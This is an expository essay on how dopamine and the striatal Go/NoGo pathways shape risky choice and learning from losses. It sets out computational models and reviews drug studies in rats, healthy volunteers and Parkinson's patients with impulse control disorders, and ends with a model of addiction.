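*On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* (Jaskir and Frank, 2023) describes an experiment in which a healthy rat climbs a barrier to get four pellets rather than take two that require no climbing. A rat with depleted dopamine takes the two, but it climbs for the four if the experimenters remove the easy pellets. It still wants the food and can still climb, but it gives more weight to the effort.

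### Mean and spread

Mikhael and Bogacz (2016), in *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, had already shown that the two weights could also record how variable a reward is. Their learning rules are

$$G \leftarrow G + \alpha[\delta]_+ - \beta G \qquad N \leftarrow N + \alpha[\delta]_- - \beta N$$

where $\delta = r - (G - N)$ is the prediction error, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is a rate of decay. $[\delta]_+$ equals the error when it is positive and zero otherwise, and $[\delta]_-$ equals the size of the error when it is negative and zero otherwise. Pleasant surprises strengthen $G$, disappointments strengthen $N$, and both weights fade.

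If we subtract one rule from the other, the error terms combine into $\delta$. $G - N$ then follows almost the same rule as the learned value $V$ and settles around $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ times the mean reward. If we add the rules, each trial contributes the size of the error whatever its sign, and $G + N$ settles around $\alpha/\beta$ times the average size of the error. An unpredictable option keeps producing errors in both directions and ends up with both weights large. The estimate of spread is rough, since $G + N$ barely changes with the spread when the spread is small compared with the mean. But it is enough to affect choice, because we can rewrite the choice strength as

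$$aG - bN = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)(G-N) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)(G+N)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are equal, only the mean matters. Spread counts in an option's favour when $a$ is larger and against it when $b$ is larger. The stored weights are the same in all three cases.

### A worked example

Suppose a person can take a sure 2 euros or play a machine that pays 6.40 euros a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The machine pays 1.60 euros on average, so it is the worse option. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the weights settle around $G = 1$ and $N = 0$ for the sure payment, and $G = 1.4$ and $N = 0.6$ for the machine.

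| $a$ | $b$ | Strength of the sure payment | Strength of the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

A change of 20% in each parameter brings the options level, and anything beyond that puts the machine ahead. Write the change as $d$, so that $a = 1 + d$ and $b = 1 - d$. The strength of an option becomes $(G - N) + d(G + N)$, and the tie comes at

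$$d = \frac{\text{lead in } G - N \text{ of the safe option}}{\text{lead in } G + N \text{ of the risky option}} = \frac{0.2}{1.0} = 0.2$$

Suppose the machine pays 4.80 euros instead of 6.40. Its weights fall to 1.05 and 0.45, and it ties with the sure payment only at $d = 0.8$. A drug that sets $a$ to 1.5 and $b$ to 0.5 would lead this person to choose the 6.40 machine over the sure payment, but not the 4.80 machine. If the machine pays only 4 euros, its $G$ is 0.875, less than that of the sure payment, so the person would take the sure payment even if the drug silenced the NoGo pathway completely.

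The amount of dopamine change needed to alter a person's choice therefore depends on how close in value the options were to begin with and how much they differ in the spread of their outcomes. This would help to explain why agonists more often affect people with a family history of gambling or a taste for novelty, who may have been closer to valuing the options equally.

The change is easier to see in people who choose more consistently. With the weights above, the softmax rule gives the 6.40 machine 45% of choices at $a = b = 1$ and 57% at $a = 1.5$, $b = 0.5$. Multiplying every $a$ and $b$ by ten makes choices more consistent, and the same relative change in weights then raises the machine's share from 12% to 95%, so the person seems to have changed their mind.

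A drug can also change only one parameter. In this example, lowering $b$ to 0.67 or raising $a$ to 1.5 produces a tie. Pramipexole would lower $b$, and tavapadon could in principle raise $a$.

### Risky levers in rats

Mikhael and Bogacz tested the choice rule on data from St. Onge and Floresco, who trained rats to choose between two levers. One lever always gave one pellet. The other gave four pellets or none, and the chance of getting four ranged from certainty to one in eight across conditions. Once the rats knew the task well, the experimenters injected drugs that activate (agonists) or block (antagonists) D1 or D2 receptors. Both agonists increased the share of risky choices, and both antagonists reduced it.

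Mikhael and Bogacz kept the learning parameters fixed and let D1 drugs change only $a$ and D2 drugs change only $b$. The fit did not constrain the direction of either change.

| Drug | Parameter the drug could change | Without drug | With drug | Other parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D1 agonist | $a$ | 1.71 | 3.13 | $b = 0.59$ |
| D2 agonist | $b$ | 1.86 | 0.39 | $a = 2.72$ |
| D1 antagonist | $a$ | 2.67 | 0.86 | $b = 1.04$ |
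| D2 antagonist | $b$ | 0.04 | 2.16 | $a = 1.95$ |

All four moved in the direction that the receptors' effects imply, but the sizes of the changes are less reliable. Each row fits three parameters to eight data points, and the values of $b$ for undrugged rats range from 0.04 to 1.86 across groups doing the same task. The D1 antagonist also shows the double role of the parameters. It lowered $a$, which made choices more random, so the rats moved towards choosing each lever half the time, including when the risky lever was a poor bet.

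Injected drugs spread through the whole brain and last for the whole session. Zalocusky and colleagues instead used light to activate specific cells in rats while they were making a decision. The rats chose between a sure reward and a gamble with the same average payoff. Jaskir and Frank report that the rats' D2 cells in the ventral striatum were more active during a decision if the previous gamble had failed. Activating those cells made risk-seeking rats choose the sure reward more often, but didn't change the choices of rats that already avoided risk.

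This is good evidence that activating D2 cells affects choice directly, because the light came on before the outcome, when the rats had nothing yet to learn from. It also rules out the possibility that activating the cells only made choices more random, since the cautious rats should then have gambled more.

### Pramipexole and levodopa in people

Evidence from people is less clear-cut. In *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity*, Riba, Krämer and colleagues (2008) gave 15 healthy young men 0.5 mg of pramipexole on one day and a placebo on another. On each trial the men bet either 5 or 25 cents and had an even chance of winning. Occasionally the experimenters doubled a win without warning.

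Thirteen men provided usable data. They chose the larger bet 47% of the time on placebo and 49% on pramipexole, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drug made a difference only after an unexpected win of 50 cents, which made the men more cautious on placebo but not on pramipexole. Under the choice rule, a lower $b$ should have favoured the larger bet on every trial, because both bets had an average payoff of about zero and the larger had more spread. A study of 13 people could easily miss a small general effect, but the main comparison doesn't fully support the paper's title.

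Riba and colleagues also scanned the men's brains and found that the response to the unexpected win in the basal ganglia and midbrain was weaker on pramipexole. They suggest that gamblers on the drug chase larger wins to make up for this weaker response. However, dopamine cells have their own D2 and D3 receptors, which reduce dopamine release when activated, so a single small dose may have partly lowered the dopamine signal it was meant to imitate.

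Levodopa avoids this problem. In 2015 Rutledge and colleagues gave it to healthy volunteers and offered them three kinds of choice: a sure gain or a gamble for a larger one, a sure loss or a gamble that might avoid it, and nothing or a gamble that could bring a gain or a loss. Every gamble had even odds. According to Jaskir and Frank, levodopa increased gambling only when there was something to gain and nothing to lose, and more so in people who received a higher effective dose (correlation 0.47). Rutledge's team explained this as an added pull towards the gamble that did not depend on how good it was.

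In *Dopamine Increases a Value-Independent Gambling Propensity*, Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) used a task designed to separate a person's baseline tendency to gamble from a preference that grows with the amount at stake and its variance. Levodopa raised the baseline tendency but did not change the preference.

Timmer, Sescousse and colleagues (2018) took the question to Parkinson's patients in *Mechanisms Underlying Dopamine-Induced Risky Choice in Parkinson's Disease With and Without Depression*. They tested 22 patients who had never been depressed around the time of their illness, 21 who were depressed or had been, and 23 healthy people. The patients came once on their usual medication, mostly levodopa with or without an agonist, and once after at least 18 hours without it. Each time they accepted or refused 169 gambles with even odds, such as winning 20 euros or losing 9. Three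 of the gambles, drawn at random at the end, counted for real money. For each person the team estimated

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{gain} - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\,\text{loss} \qquad P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mu U + c)}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is loss aversion (at $\lambda = 2$, losing a euro counts twice as much as winning one), $\mu$ is the inverse temperature, and $c$ is a bias towards or away from gambling regardless of the stakes.

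In the patients without depression, medication moved the median bias from −2.71 to −1.05. Loss aversion did not change significantly, going from 1.01 to 1.16. Without medication, a patient with these median values would accept a gamble half the time when it was worth about 3 euros on average. With medication, the gamble would have to be worth about 1 euro.

But the overall share of gambles that patients in this group accepted did not change significantly, rising from 56.3% to 60.2%. Healthy people accepted 62.2%. The bias appears only after the model separates it from loss aversion, which shifted slightly the other way. Timmer and colleagues point out that medicated patients gambled no more than healthy people, and that the unusual result was their caution off medication. This doesn't fit the overdose hypothesis. None of the patients had a gambling disorder, though, so the study shows the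 drugs' common effect and may not help explain the rare cases in which they lead to one.

In patients with a history of depression, the bias did not change significantly. Their loss aversion fell from 1.51 to 1.19, and it fell more in those whose mood was lower off medication. This fall was not significant, and its difference from the change in the other group was barely significant ($p = 0.046$), so Timmer and colleagues call for replication. If the result holds up, it would matter clinically, because depression is a risk factor for impulse control disorders.

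Other teams have found no general effect. Symmonds, Wright and colleagues (2013), in *Assaying the Effect of Levodopa on the Evaluation of Risk*, gave 100 mg to two groups of 20 healthy people and found no systematic change in their attitude to variance or to lopsided odds. This agrees with Rigoli and colleagues' finding on the preference for variance but doesn't confirm the baseline effect. *Baseline impulsivity may moderate L-DOPA effects on value-based decision-making* describes a larger trial, with 87 people and a 150 mg dose. Levodopa had no main effect on impulsive choice, but it made the more impulsive participants less inclined to gamble for gains. One explanation is that both too little and too much dopamine make people impulsive, so the same dose can push different people in opposite directions.

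### Does the choice rule survive?

The choice rule makes two predictions about these experiments. If $G$ is the possible gain and $N$ the possible loss, loss aversion is $b/a$, and more dopamine should lower it. If $G + N$ tracks spread, the drug's effect should grow with the stakes. The human results go against both predictions, except perhaps in patients who have been depressed. Levodopa seems to add the same push whatever the stakes.

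A push toward gambling that grows with the stakes would make large, ruinous bets especially attractive to patients. A constant push worth a euro or two hardly affects a decision about thousands, but it could repeatedly lead a patient to make one more small bet, as on a slot machine. Losses from small bets can also add up and empty a bank account.

Mikhael and Bogacz can fairly reply that their model covers values learned by repeated experience, whereas Rutledge, Rigoli and Timmer told participants the odds before each choice. People behave very differently in the two situations, and other circuits probably handle stated risks. One candidate is the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the temples. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* reports that people with damage there place higher bets and take less notice of the odds. The evidence is closer to the model when patients learn from experience.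 In a card game with safe and risky decks, medicated Parkinson's patients choose the risky decks more often than healthy people do, but patients who haven't started medication or have stopped it do not. A gambler at a slot machine also learns from experience, but by now he knows the odds are against him, so neither kind of experiment fully matches his situation.

Mikhael and Bogacz acknowledge that one series of experiments is a harder problem for their model. Parkinson's patients learned which of several Japanese characters was usually "correct" and later chose among them in new pairs. On medication, they were better at choosing the character that was right 80% of the time than at avoiding the one that was right 20% of the time. Off medication, it was the other way round. Whether they were medicated during the test seemed to matter more than whether they were medicated while learning. OpAL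 reproduces this pattern, but the Mikhael–Bogacz model gives the reverse because it assigns the largest total weight to the character that was right half the time. Mikhael and Bogacz suggest that the word "correct" may not act on the brain as a reward does, and predict that the effect would shrink or reverse if people were paid in money.

### OpAL*: when a shift is useful

OpAL multiplies the prediction error by the weight being updated, so strong weights grow faster. As a result, $G$ becomes good at separating options that are often rewarded, and $N$ at separating options that are rarely rewarded. With long training, however, both weights can decay to zero, and $a$ and $b$ then have no effect. Jaskir and Frank corrected this in a revised model, OpAL*, by slowing learning as the agent becomes more certain and by scaling the errors to the range of possible rewards.

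OpAL* also sets its own dopamine level, using a running estimate of how often its choices are rewarded overall. Once it can place that rate above half with enough confidence, it raises $a$ and lowers $b$. If the rate is below half, it does the opposite. In the worked example, $d$ makes the same change. The agent then relies on the weights that best separate good options from very good ones when rewards are common, and on those that best separate bad options from worse ones when rewards are rare.

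Ordinary learning programs do poorly when rewards are rare, because even the best option usually fails to pay. Its estimated value then drops, and the program switches to a worse option and keeps going back and forth for a long time. In simulations where the best option paid 30% of the time and the alternatives paid 20%, OpAL* settled sooner than standard methods. Its advantage over a version with fixed dopamine roughly doubled as the number of options rose from two to six.

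People behave in a similar way without a drug. In an economics experiment that Jaskir and Frank simulate, participants were more willing to give up a sure $2.70 for an even chance of $7.13 when the other offers in that block were generous than when they were meagre. A drug that raises dopamine would then make people choose as if the offers around them were more generous than they are. To simulate Rutledge's experiment, Jaskir and Frank let each offer set the dopamine level according to its value and let levodopa amplify only the rises. Simulated gambling then increased only for gains, as it had in the volunteers. They chose this assumption after seeing the data, but it leads to a test. An approach bias should increase gambling even when the possible win is smaller than the sure payment, whereas OpAL* predicts no increase there.

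The advantage of OpAL* depends on correctly estimating how rewarding the surroundings are. A dopamine level that doesn't match the surroundings hurts performance, most of all where rewards are rare. A patient taking a dopamine agonist faces this mismatch at a slot machine, because most plays lose while the drug keeps dopamine signalling at a level suited to frequent rewards.

### A rival account

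Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the Mikhael–Bogacz model so that dopamine also signals novelty, which encourages the agent to try options it knows little about. In their simulations OpAL* did badly against this model. Hewson, Jaskir and Frank (2025) replied in *Many roads to minimizing regret* that the comparison was faulty. They pointed out that Wang's team had tuned the other models with an optimiser but had tried only a coarse set of values for OpAL*, none of which allowed enough exploration among ten options. Wang's team had also started its weights at 0.5 instead of 1 and capped them at 10. After these corrections both models performed very well.

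Two of the three people who wrote the reply built OpAL*, and they admit that their optimiser sometimes gave inconsistent results. They also report that when rewards varied continuously, OpAL* did just as well with its dopamine adjustment switched off. Its strength there came from having two sets of weights, so these simulations do not support the idea that the system works because dopamine changes with how rewarding the surroundings are.

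The two models suggest that a drug may make a patient's surroundings seem richer or make uncertain options seem more worth exploring. Timmer and colleagues favour something like the second explanation for the constant bias they found. An experiment could distinguish the two by offering medicated patients familiar gambles in rich surroundings and unfamiliar gambles in poor ones, then comparing how much the drug increases gambling in each case.

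In either case, a drug that acted only on $a$ and $b$ would not make a patient keep gambling after he stopped taking it. He would play the machine more often while on the drug, but each play would bring $G$ and $N$ closer to the machine's actual payoffs, so he would come off the drug knowing better than before that the machine was a bad bet. For the gambling to continue after the drug is stopped, something must also have gone wrong with the prediction errors he learns from. For instance, he may have learned less from each loss.

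## How altered dopamine changes what is learned

Patients on a dopamine agonist might learn too little from their losses. The leading explanation is that the drug masks the brief dips in dopamine that follow a disappointment.

### How a steady drug hides a disappointment

Suppose a man half expects to win a spin on a slot machine and loses. His dopamine cells pause for a fraction of a second, the dopamine level in his striatum falls, and dopamine comes off the D2 receptors on his NoGo cells. Dopamine normally quiets these cells, so they become more active. The connections that were carrying signals about the machine at that moment grow stronger, and the NoGo pathway holds him back a little more the next time he sees it. In the models with two weights per action, the loss raises $N$.

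If the man takes pramipexole, his dopamine cells still pause, but the drug stays on the receptors. When dopamine and a drug compete for the same receptors, the share they fill together is

$$\text{occupancy} = \frac{x + y}{1 + x + y}$$

where $x$ is the concentration of dopamine divided by the concentration at which dopamine alone would fill half the receptors, and $y$ is the same ratio for the drug. Suppose that $x$ is normally 3 and falls to 0.3 during a dip. Without the drug, occupancy drops from 75% to 23%. With enough drug to make $y$ equal to 9, it drops only from 92% to 90%. (I have invented these numbers to show the effect.) The dopamine dip is as deep as before, but the NoGo cells receive almost no sign of it, and $N$ hardly grows.

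He can still learn from wins through the Go pathway, because a burst of dopamine also acts on D1 receptors, which pramipexole and ropinirole leave largely free. The drug may weaken the bursts too, by acting on the dopamine cells' own receptors. His view of the machine depends on whether the drug weakens learning from losses more than learning from wins.

Levodopa should distort learning less than dopamine agonists do. *Dopaminergic Medication Modulates Learning from Feedback and Error-Related Negativity in Parkinson's Disease* (Volpato, Schiff and colleagues, 2016) describes a model by Moustafa and colleagues in which levodopa restores both the background level of dopamine and its bursts and dips, while agonists restore only the background level. That would fit the much lower rate of impulse control disorders (ICDs) among patients who take levodopa alone.

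The drug stops acting on the receptors when it clears from the body. But by then the man has played hundreds of spins without learning properly from his losses, and stopping the drug doesn't make up for that missed learning. A temporary change in level can therefore produce a learned shift.

### When losses teach less than wins

A small change to the simple learning rule shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a bet wins 1 euro with probability 0.45 and otherwise loses 1 euro. Let the learning rate be $u$ after a win and $d$ after a loss. A win changes the learned value $V$ by $u(1 - V)$ and a loss changes it by $d(-1 - V)$, so the average change per play is

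$$0.45\,u\,(1 - V) - 0.55\,d\,(1 + V)$$

$V$ stops drifting when this is zero, which happens at

$$V = \frac{0.45u - 0.55d}{0.45u + 0.55d}$$

| $d$ as a share of $u$ | Settled value of the bet |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | −0.10 |
| 90% | −0.05 |
| 82% | 0 |
| 50% | +0.24 |
| 25% | +0.53 |
| 0% | +1.00 |

With equal learning rates, the player correctly learns that he loses 10 cents per bet on average. If $d$ is less than 0.45/0.55 of $u$, or about 82%, he learns a positive value instead. If $d$ is half of $u$, he values the bet as though it paid him 24 cents each time. If $d$ is zero, he ends up expecting to win every time, however often he loses.

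A smaller distortion is enough to give a fairer game a positive learned value. A bet on red in European roulette wins 18 times in 37, so its learned value turns positive when $d$ falls below 18/19 of $u$, or about 95%.

Unequal learning inflates the value of uncertain options only. A payment that is always the same produces no errors once the person has learned it, and its learned value ends up correct whatever $u$ and $d$ are. Someone who learns unequally would therefore overvalue gambling but not a fixed salary. The account is less convincing for compulsive shopping or eating. The bill or the extra weight comes later, so there is rarely a sharp disappointment at the time and there are few dopamine dips for the drug to mask.

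The rule also predicts that if both learning rates return to 0.1 once the drug is gone, a value of +0.24 falls below zero after about 12 further plays on average. At a rate of 0.01, this takes about 120 plays. A patient who stops the drug but keeps gambling should therefore learn fairly soon that the bet is a bad one, whereas a patient who also stops gambling would keep the inflated value. So past unequal learning can't fully explain why someone gambles heavily for years after stopping the drug.

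Patients on an agonist also can't all learn this unequally and act on the result, because most never gamble compulsively. Many never visit a casino, and those who do can still remember that the odds are against them.

### Is a dip really a prediction error?

The hidden-dip account assumes that bursts and dips of dopamine signal to the striatum whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. Deng and colleagues cite the blocking experiment, in which a pulse of light made animals learn about a redundant cue, and a similar experiment that used light to suppress dopamine cells. The second result suggests that the cells signal the difference between prediction and reality, not the prediction itself.

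Some researchers think instead that phasic dopamine sets the learning rate, while the brain works out elsewhere whether the outcome was good or bad. On this view, if an agonist multiplied $u$ and $d$ by the same number, that number would cancel out of the formula. The bet would still settle at −0.10, and the player would only learn faster or more slowly. A faster learner's values follow recent results more closely, so he might overvalue the machine after a lucky evening, but a few losses would correct him.

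The blocking experiment is hard to explain if dopamine only sets the learning rate. The animals already expected the reward, so the error was zero and a higher learning rate should have had no effect, yet they learned when given an artificial dopamine pulse. The learning-rate account could still be right, because an artificial pulse may be stronger than anything the brain produces and may do things that natural dopamine does not.

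According to another theory, the brain learns causes by working backwards from outcomes. A burst of dopamine marks an event as worth explaining, and the brain then looks for what usually came before it. If a gambler's only big wins happen at a slot machine, the machine precedes nearly every win, so it looks like a strong cause of winning even if he takes no drug. Even many losses do little to weaken this link, because the learning starts from the wins. An agonist could make this worse if it caused trivial wins to count as important events, but it isn't obvious how steady stimulation of D2 receptors would imitate a well-timed burst.

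If either rival theory is right, patients might still learn less from losses, but a hidden dip in dopamine would no longer adequately explain why. The experiments with patients mostly measure whether they learn less from losses, which researchers can determine without settling what dopamine signals.

### Patients on and off medication

The best-known experiment is the one with Japanese characters that caused trouble for Mikhael and Bogacz's model. In *By Carrot or by Stick* (2004), Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly tested Parkinson's patients who took levodopa, some of them with a dopamine agonist as well. The patients chose between new pairs of characters without feedback. Choosing the character that had been right 80% of the time (A) showed learning from good outcomes, and avoiding the one that had been right 20% of the time (B) showed learning from bad ones.

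Patients on medication chose A 78% of the time, and patients off medication avoided B 82% of the time. The analysis covered only nine patients on medication, nine off it and 11 healthy people, because the team excluded participants who could not reliably choose A over B. The drug's effect differed significantly between choosing A and avoiding B ($p = 0.04$), but neither effect was significant on its own ($p = 0.14$ for choosing A and $p = 0.07$ for avoiding B). The pattern was the same in a second task with 17 patients on medication and eight off it, where patients off medication were significantly better at avoiding bad options ($p = 0.047$).

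Frank and colleagues also checked how often patients' switches to the other character in the first 100 trials of learning came after "incorrect" feedback on the previous trial with that pair. This was true of 62% of switches off medication and 49% on medication ($p = 0.025$). There was no such difference after "correct" feedback. These results come from the learning stage itself and suggest that medication affects learning from losses, as the hidden-dip account predicts. But if patients switched more at random on medication, that would also lower the percentage.

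Cools, Altamirano and D'Esposito (2006), in *Reversal learning in Parkinson's disease depends on medication status and outcome valence*, tested 10 Parkinson's patients on medication, 10 off it and 12 healthy people on a task in which the good and bad options swap places. Medicated patients had trouble when an unexpected punishment signalled the swap, and those on pramipexole had the most trouble. We should see this difference if pramipexole hides dips in dopamine better than levodopa does.

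Volpato and colleagues found more direct support for a special role of agonists, though in only 10 patients. Nine of them took a long-acting agonist throughout, and the researchers tested each patient shortly after a dose of levodopa and again half an hour before the next dose. Patients chose the best picture 74% of the time in the first test and 79% in the second. They avoided the worst picture only 44% of the time in the first test and 35% in the second, compared with 63% in healthy people. Frank's patients avoided bad options well when off medication, but these patients did so poorly in both states. Volpato and colleagues suggest that the agonist hid the dopamine dips throughout. They had no comparison group without an agonist, and the second test measured a much weaker "off" state than a night without medication.

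### Patients who start an agonist

The effects of an agonist are hard to isolate in people who have taken several drugs for years. *Reward-learning and the novelty-seeking personality* (Bódi, Kéri and colleagues, 2009) compared 26 patients who had never taken medication, 22 who had recently started an agonist (pramipexole or ropinirole) and took no other dopamine drug, and 20 healthy people. The patients were unusually young, about 45 on average. The team then put the 26 untreated patients on an agonist and tested them again after 12 weeks.

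On each of 160 trials, participants saw one of four images and guessed whether it belonged to category A or B. For two of the images, a correct guess won 25 points and a wrong one won nothing. For the other two, a wrong guess lost 25 points and a correct one lost nothing. The task measures learning from wins and learning from losses on separate images, whereas a patient in Frank's task could learn about both characters from a single result.

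Untreated patients learned less from wins than healthy people, and more from losses. After 12 weeks on an agonist, the same patients learned from wins about as well as healthy people, but they had become much worse at learning from losses. Their novelty-seeking scores rose from 17.0 to 20.3, close to the healthy average of 20.8. The separate group already on an agonist averaged 25.0, and in that group, people with higher scores learned better from wins (correlation 0.75).

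This is the best evidence that agonists, and not only levodopa, weaken learning from losses in people. It also matches an earlier simulation by Frank's team, in which medication mainly impaired learning from punishment. But the patients knew they were starting treatment, and there was no placebo group. None of them had developed compulsive behaviour, so the change in learning was evidently not enough to cause it within 12 weeks.

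The effect is also surprisingly large. Partial eta squared is the share of variation an effect accounts for once other effects are set aside. It is about 0.87 for the difference between Bódi's three groups in learning from wins and losses, and 0.14 for the corresponding effect in Frank's study. The designs differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but effects as large as 0.87 are rare in behavioural experiments.

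Brain scans give weaker support. *Dopamine agonist treatment increases sensitivity to gamble outcomes in the hippocampus* reports scans of previously untreated patients before and after several weeks on an agonist. Their response to reward increased in only some of the regions that normally respond, most strongly in and around the hippocampus, which is better known for its role in memory. The increase was greatest at low doses, and the researchers call for a larger double-blind study.

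### Patients with an impulse control disorder

If unequal learning causes ICDs, patients with an ICD should learn more unequally than patients who take the same drugs without developing one. Balasubramani, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying the Basal Ganglia Network Model Markers for Medication-Induced Impulsivity*, gave Bódi's task in Cairo to 16 medicated patients with an ICD, 14 medicated patients without one, 26 patients off medication and 20 healthy people. The patients with an ICD chose better on images that could win points, and the patients off medication chose better on images that could lose points. The patients with an ICD also responded faster than the other medicated patients.

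The team then simulated the basal ganglia to see which changes would reproduce these results. In the simplest form of their model, an action's attractiveness is

$$U = Q - \alpha\,\text{sign}(Q)\,h$$

where $Q$ is its learned value, $h$ is its risk (how much its outcomes vary) and $\alpha$, which in this model is not a learning rate, is the person's sensitivity to risk. For an action with a positive value, risk makes it less attractive. In the simulation, dopamine carries the prediction error and serotonin sets $\alpha$. To reproduce the behaviour of patients with an ICD, Balasubramani and colleagues had to reduce sensitivity to both punishment and risk.

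So a weaker response to losses was not enough to fit the data. This doesn't show that the patients' serotonin had changed, because nobody measured it, and a lower $\alpha$ would improve the fit whatever its cause in the brain. A drug that makes the NoGo pathway count for less at the moment of choice could have a similar effect.

Valerie Voon has also studied compulsive patients. Grogan, Tsivos and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson’s disease*, count her team's 2010 study among those that linked higher dopamine to more learning from reward and less from punishment. Scanferla and Djamshidian also report that patients with impulse control disorders have abnormal inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response, which should depend on the NoGo pathway.

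These comparisons can't show whether the drug changed the patients or whether they already differed. *Dopamine and reward hypersensitivity in Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorder* reports that the pupils of patients with an ICD responded differently to reward from those of other patients, both on and off medication. The difference remained when the researchers excluded patients taking an agonist. This suggests that some people respond strongly to reward regardless of their current medication, though past treatment could also have caused this.

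### Learning or choosing?

In most of these experiments, patients learned and chose in the same drug state. A drug that left learning unchanged but reduced the weight of $N$ during choice would also make people seem worse at learning from losses. Even Bódi's result could be explained this way, since her patients were on the agonist throughout the second test.

Grogan and colleagues describe two experiments that separated learning from testing. In one, Shiner and colleagues in 2012 left an hour between the two, so that some patients could learn off medication and choose on it. Patients were better at picking the best options when they were on medication during the test, but medication during learning made no difference. Prediction-error signals in the striatum were also the same on and off medication.

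Smittenaar and colleagues went further in the same year. Their participants chose among options and saw one of two shapes after each choice, without knowing that the shapes meant anything. The experimenters explained only afterwards that one shape stood for winning money and the other for losing it. Medicated patients were then better at choosing the best option and worse at avoiding the worst. The patients had no rewards to learn from, so the drug must have changed how they used what they knew.

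*Impulse Control Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* describes a study by Pessiglione and colleagues that compared 100 mg of levodopa with haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, in healthy volunteers. People on levodopa had larger prediction-error signals in the ventral striatum and chose the most rewarding option more often, which looks like an effect on learning. But Grogan and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that drugs acting on D2 receptors mainly change how people express what they have learned.

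Grogan's team ran three experiments, each with 18 patients. In the first, patients learned either on or off medication and chose among new pairs of options a day later, again on or off medication. Some patients learned on the drug and chose after at least 15 hours without it, which was the most direct test of a learned shift. Medication did not change how well patients chose the best option or avoided the worst, whether they took it for learning or for the test. A model with the same learning rates on and off medication fitted the learning data best. The second experiment dropped the delay and also found no effect of medication.

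The third experiment copied Frank's original task, and again medication made no difference. This result is the easiest to discount because the participants barely learned the task. Patients on medication chose A 53% of the time and patients off it avoided B 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People who have learned almost nothing can't show whether they learned it from wins or losses. Poor learning can't explain the results of the first two experiments, however, because patients in those reached about 78% correct by the end of learning. Grogan and colleagues also cite evidence that the task is unreliable. When other researchers retested people after seven or eight weeks, many who had seemed to learn mainly from wins now seemed to learn mainly from losses, or the reverse.

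One difference in Grogan's first experiment was that patients who learned on medication and were off it the next day remembered the pairs better than patients who were off it on both days ($p = 0.011$). All the patients took their medication again straight after the first session, so the two groups differed in dopamine for only about an hour and a half after learning. Dopamine may help stabilize memories. Better memory for wins and losses alike would not make a bad bet seem good, but it could make an inflated value last longer.

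Medication can also change how much people earn by changing how they search. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* reports that patients on levodopa earned more than patients off it in a game where they clicked on a grid for rewards ($d = 1.4$, a very large difference). The patients off medication did more directed exploration, which means choosing options because their rewards are uncertain. This doesn't fit well with the idea that more dopamine makes people try unfamiliar options, at least for levodopa in this game. It also means that a patient's winnings alone are a poor measure of how well he learns from each outcome.

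These results support an effect on choice more strongly than an effect on learning, but they don't rule out an effect on learning that is large enough to matter. Grogan's patients took levodopa, agonists or both, and levodopa should hide dips in dopamine less well than agonists do. An experiment with 18 patients will also usually miss all but a large effect, whereas the roulette player needs to learn only about 5% less from losses than from wins to start valuing a losing bet. Over thousands of spins, a bias too small to detect in 160 trials could produce a firm preference.

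An experiment could combine the strengths of these designs. Researchers would recruit patients like Bódi's who are about to start treatment with an agonist alone, randomly assign some to wait, teach both groups the same gambles, and test everyone after the drug had cleared. If agonists weaken learning from losses as much as Bódi and colleagues reported, 20 patients in each group would be enough to detect the effect.

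## Addiction as learned distortion of motivation

Pramipexole increases a patient's dopamine signalling all day, whatever he is doing, whereas smoking cocaine causes a surge within seconds. Because the surge follows one particular act so closely, addictive drugs are the clearest case of artificial dopamine changing what a person pursues. Researchers disagree about whether the drug inflates a stored value, makes stored values influence behaviour more strongly, or shifts control of behaviour to a different part of the brain. The answer matters for a patient who gambles compulsively on pramipexole and then stops taking it. Only new experience can correct an inflated value, but a stronger influence might fade by itself, or might last for years even though the stored values are accurate.

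### A signal that learning cannot cancel

Under the simple learning rule, a reward stops teaching once the person fully expects it. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that cocaine never reaches this point. In his model, the prediction error on taking the drug is

$$\delta = \max\{\gamma^{d}(R + V') - V + D,\; D\} \qquad V \leftarrow V + \eta\,\delta$$

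$V$ is the learned value of the situation in which the person takes the drug, $V'$ is the value of the situation that follows, and $R$ is the drug's ordinary reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay, and $d$ is the delay. $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $D$ is the dopamine surge that the drug causes chemically. The error is the larger of the two expressions in the braces, so it is never less than $D$. Each dose therefore raises $V$ by at least $\eta D$, and $n$ doses raise it by at least $n\eta D$.

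Redish's simulations used $R = 1$ and $D = 0.025$. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the reward comes at once and nothing of value follows it. The learned value then takes about 36 doses to reach 1, the drug's true value. Each later dose adds 0.0025, so another 400 doses bring the learned value to 2, and it keeps rising as long as the person keeps taking the drug.

The extra dopamine causes the runaway only because the error has a floor. Without the floor, the error would be $1 - V + 0.025$, which reaches zero when $V$ is 1.025, so learning would stop with the user overvaluing the drug by 2.5%. The claim to test is therefore that no amount of expectation can cancel the drug's signal.

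In the simulations, agents chose between the drug and another reward. Agents with more drug experience needed a larger alternative before they would choose it over the drug, but a large enough alternative still worked. Raising the cost of the drug reduced how often agents took it, though only about half as steeply as for a natural reward. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit, so he tried a version in which each dose made dopamine 1% less effective. The agents behaved much the same, and all values stayed finite.

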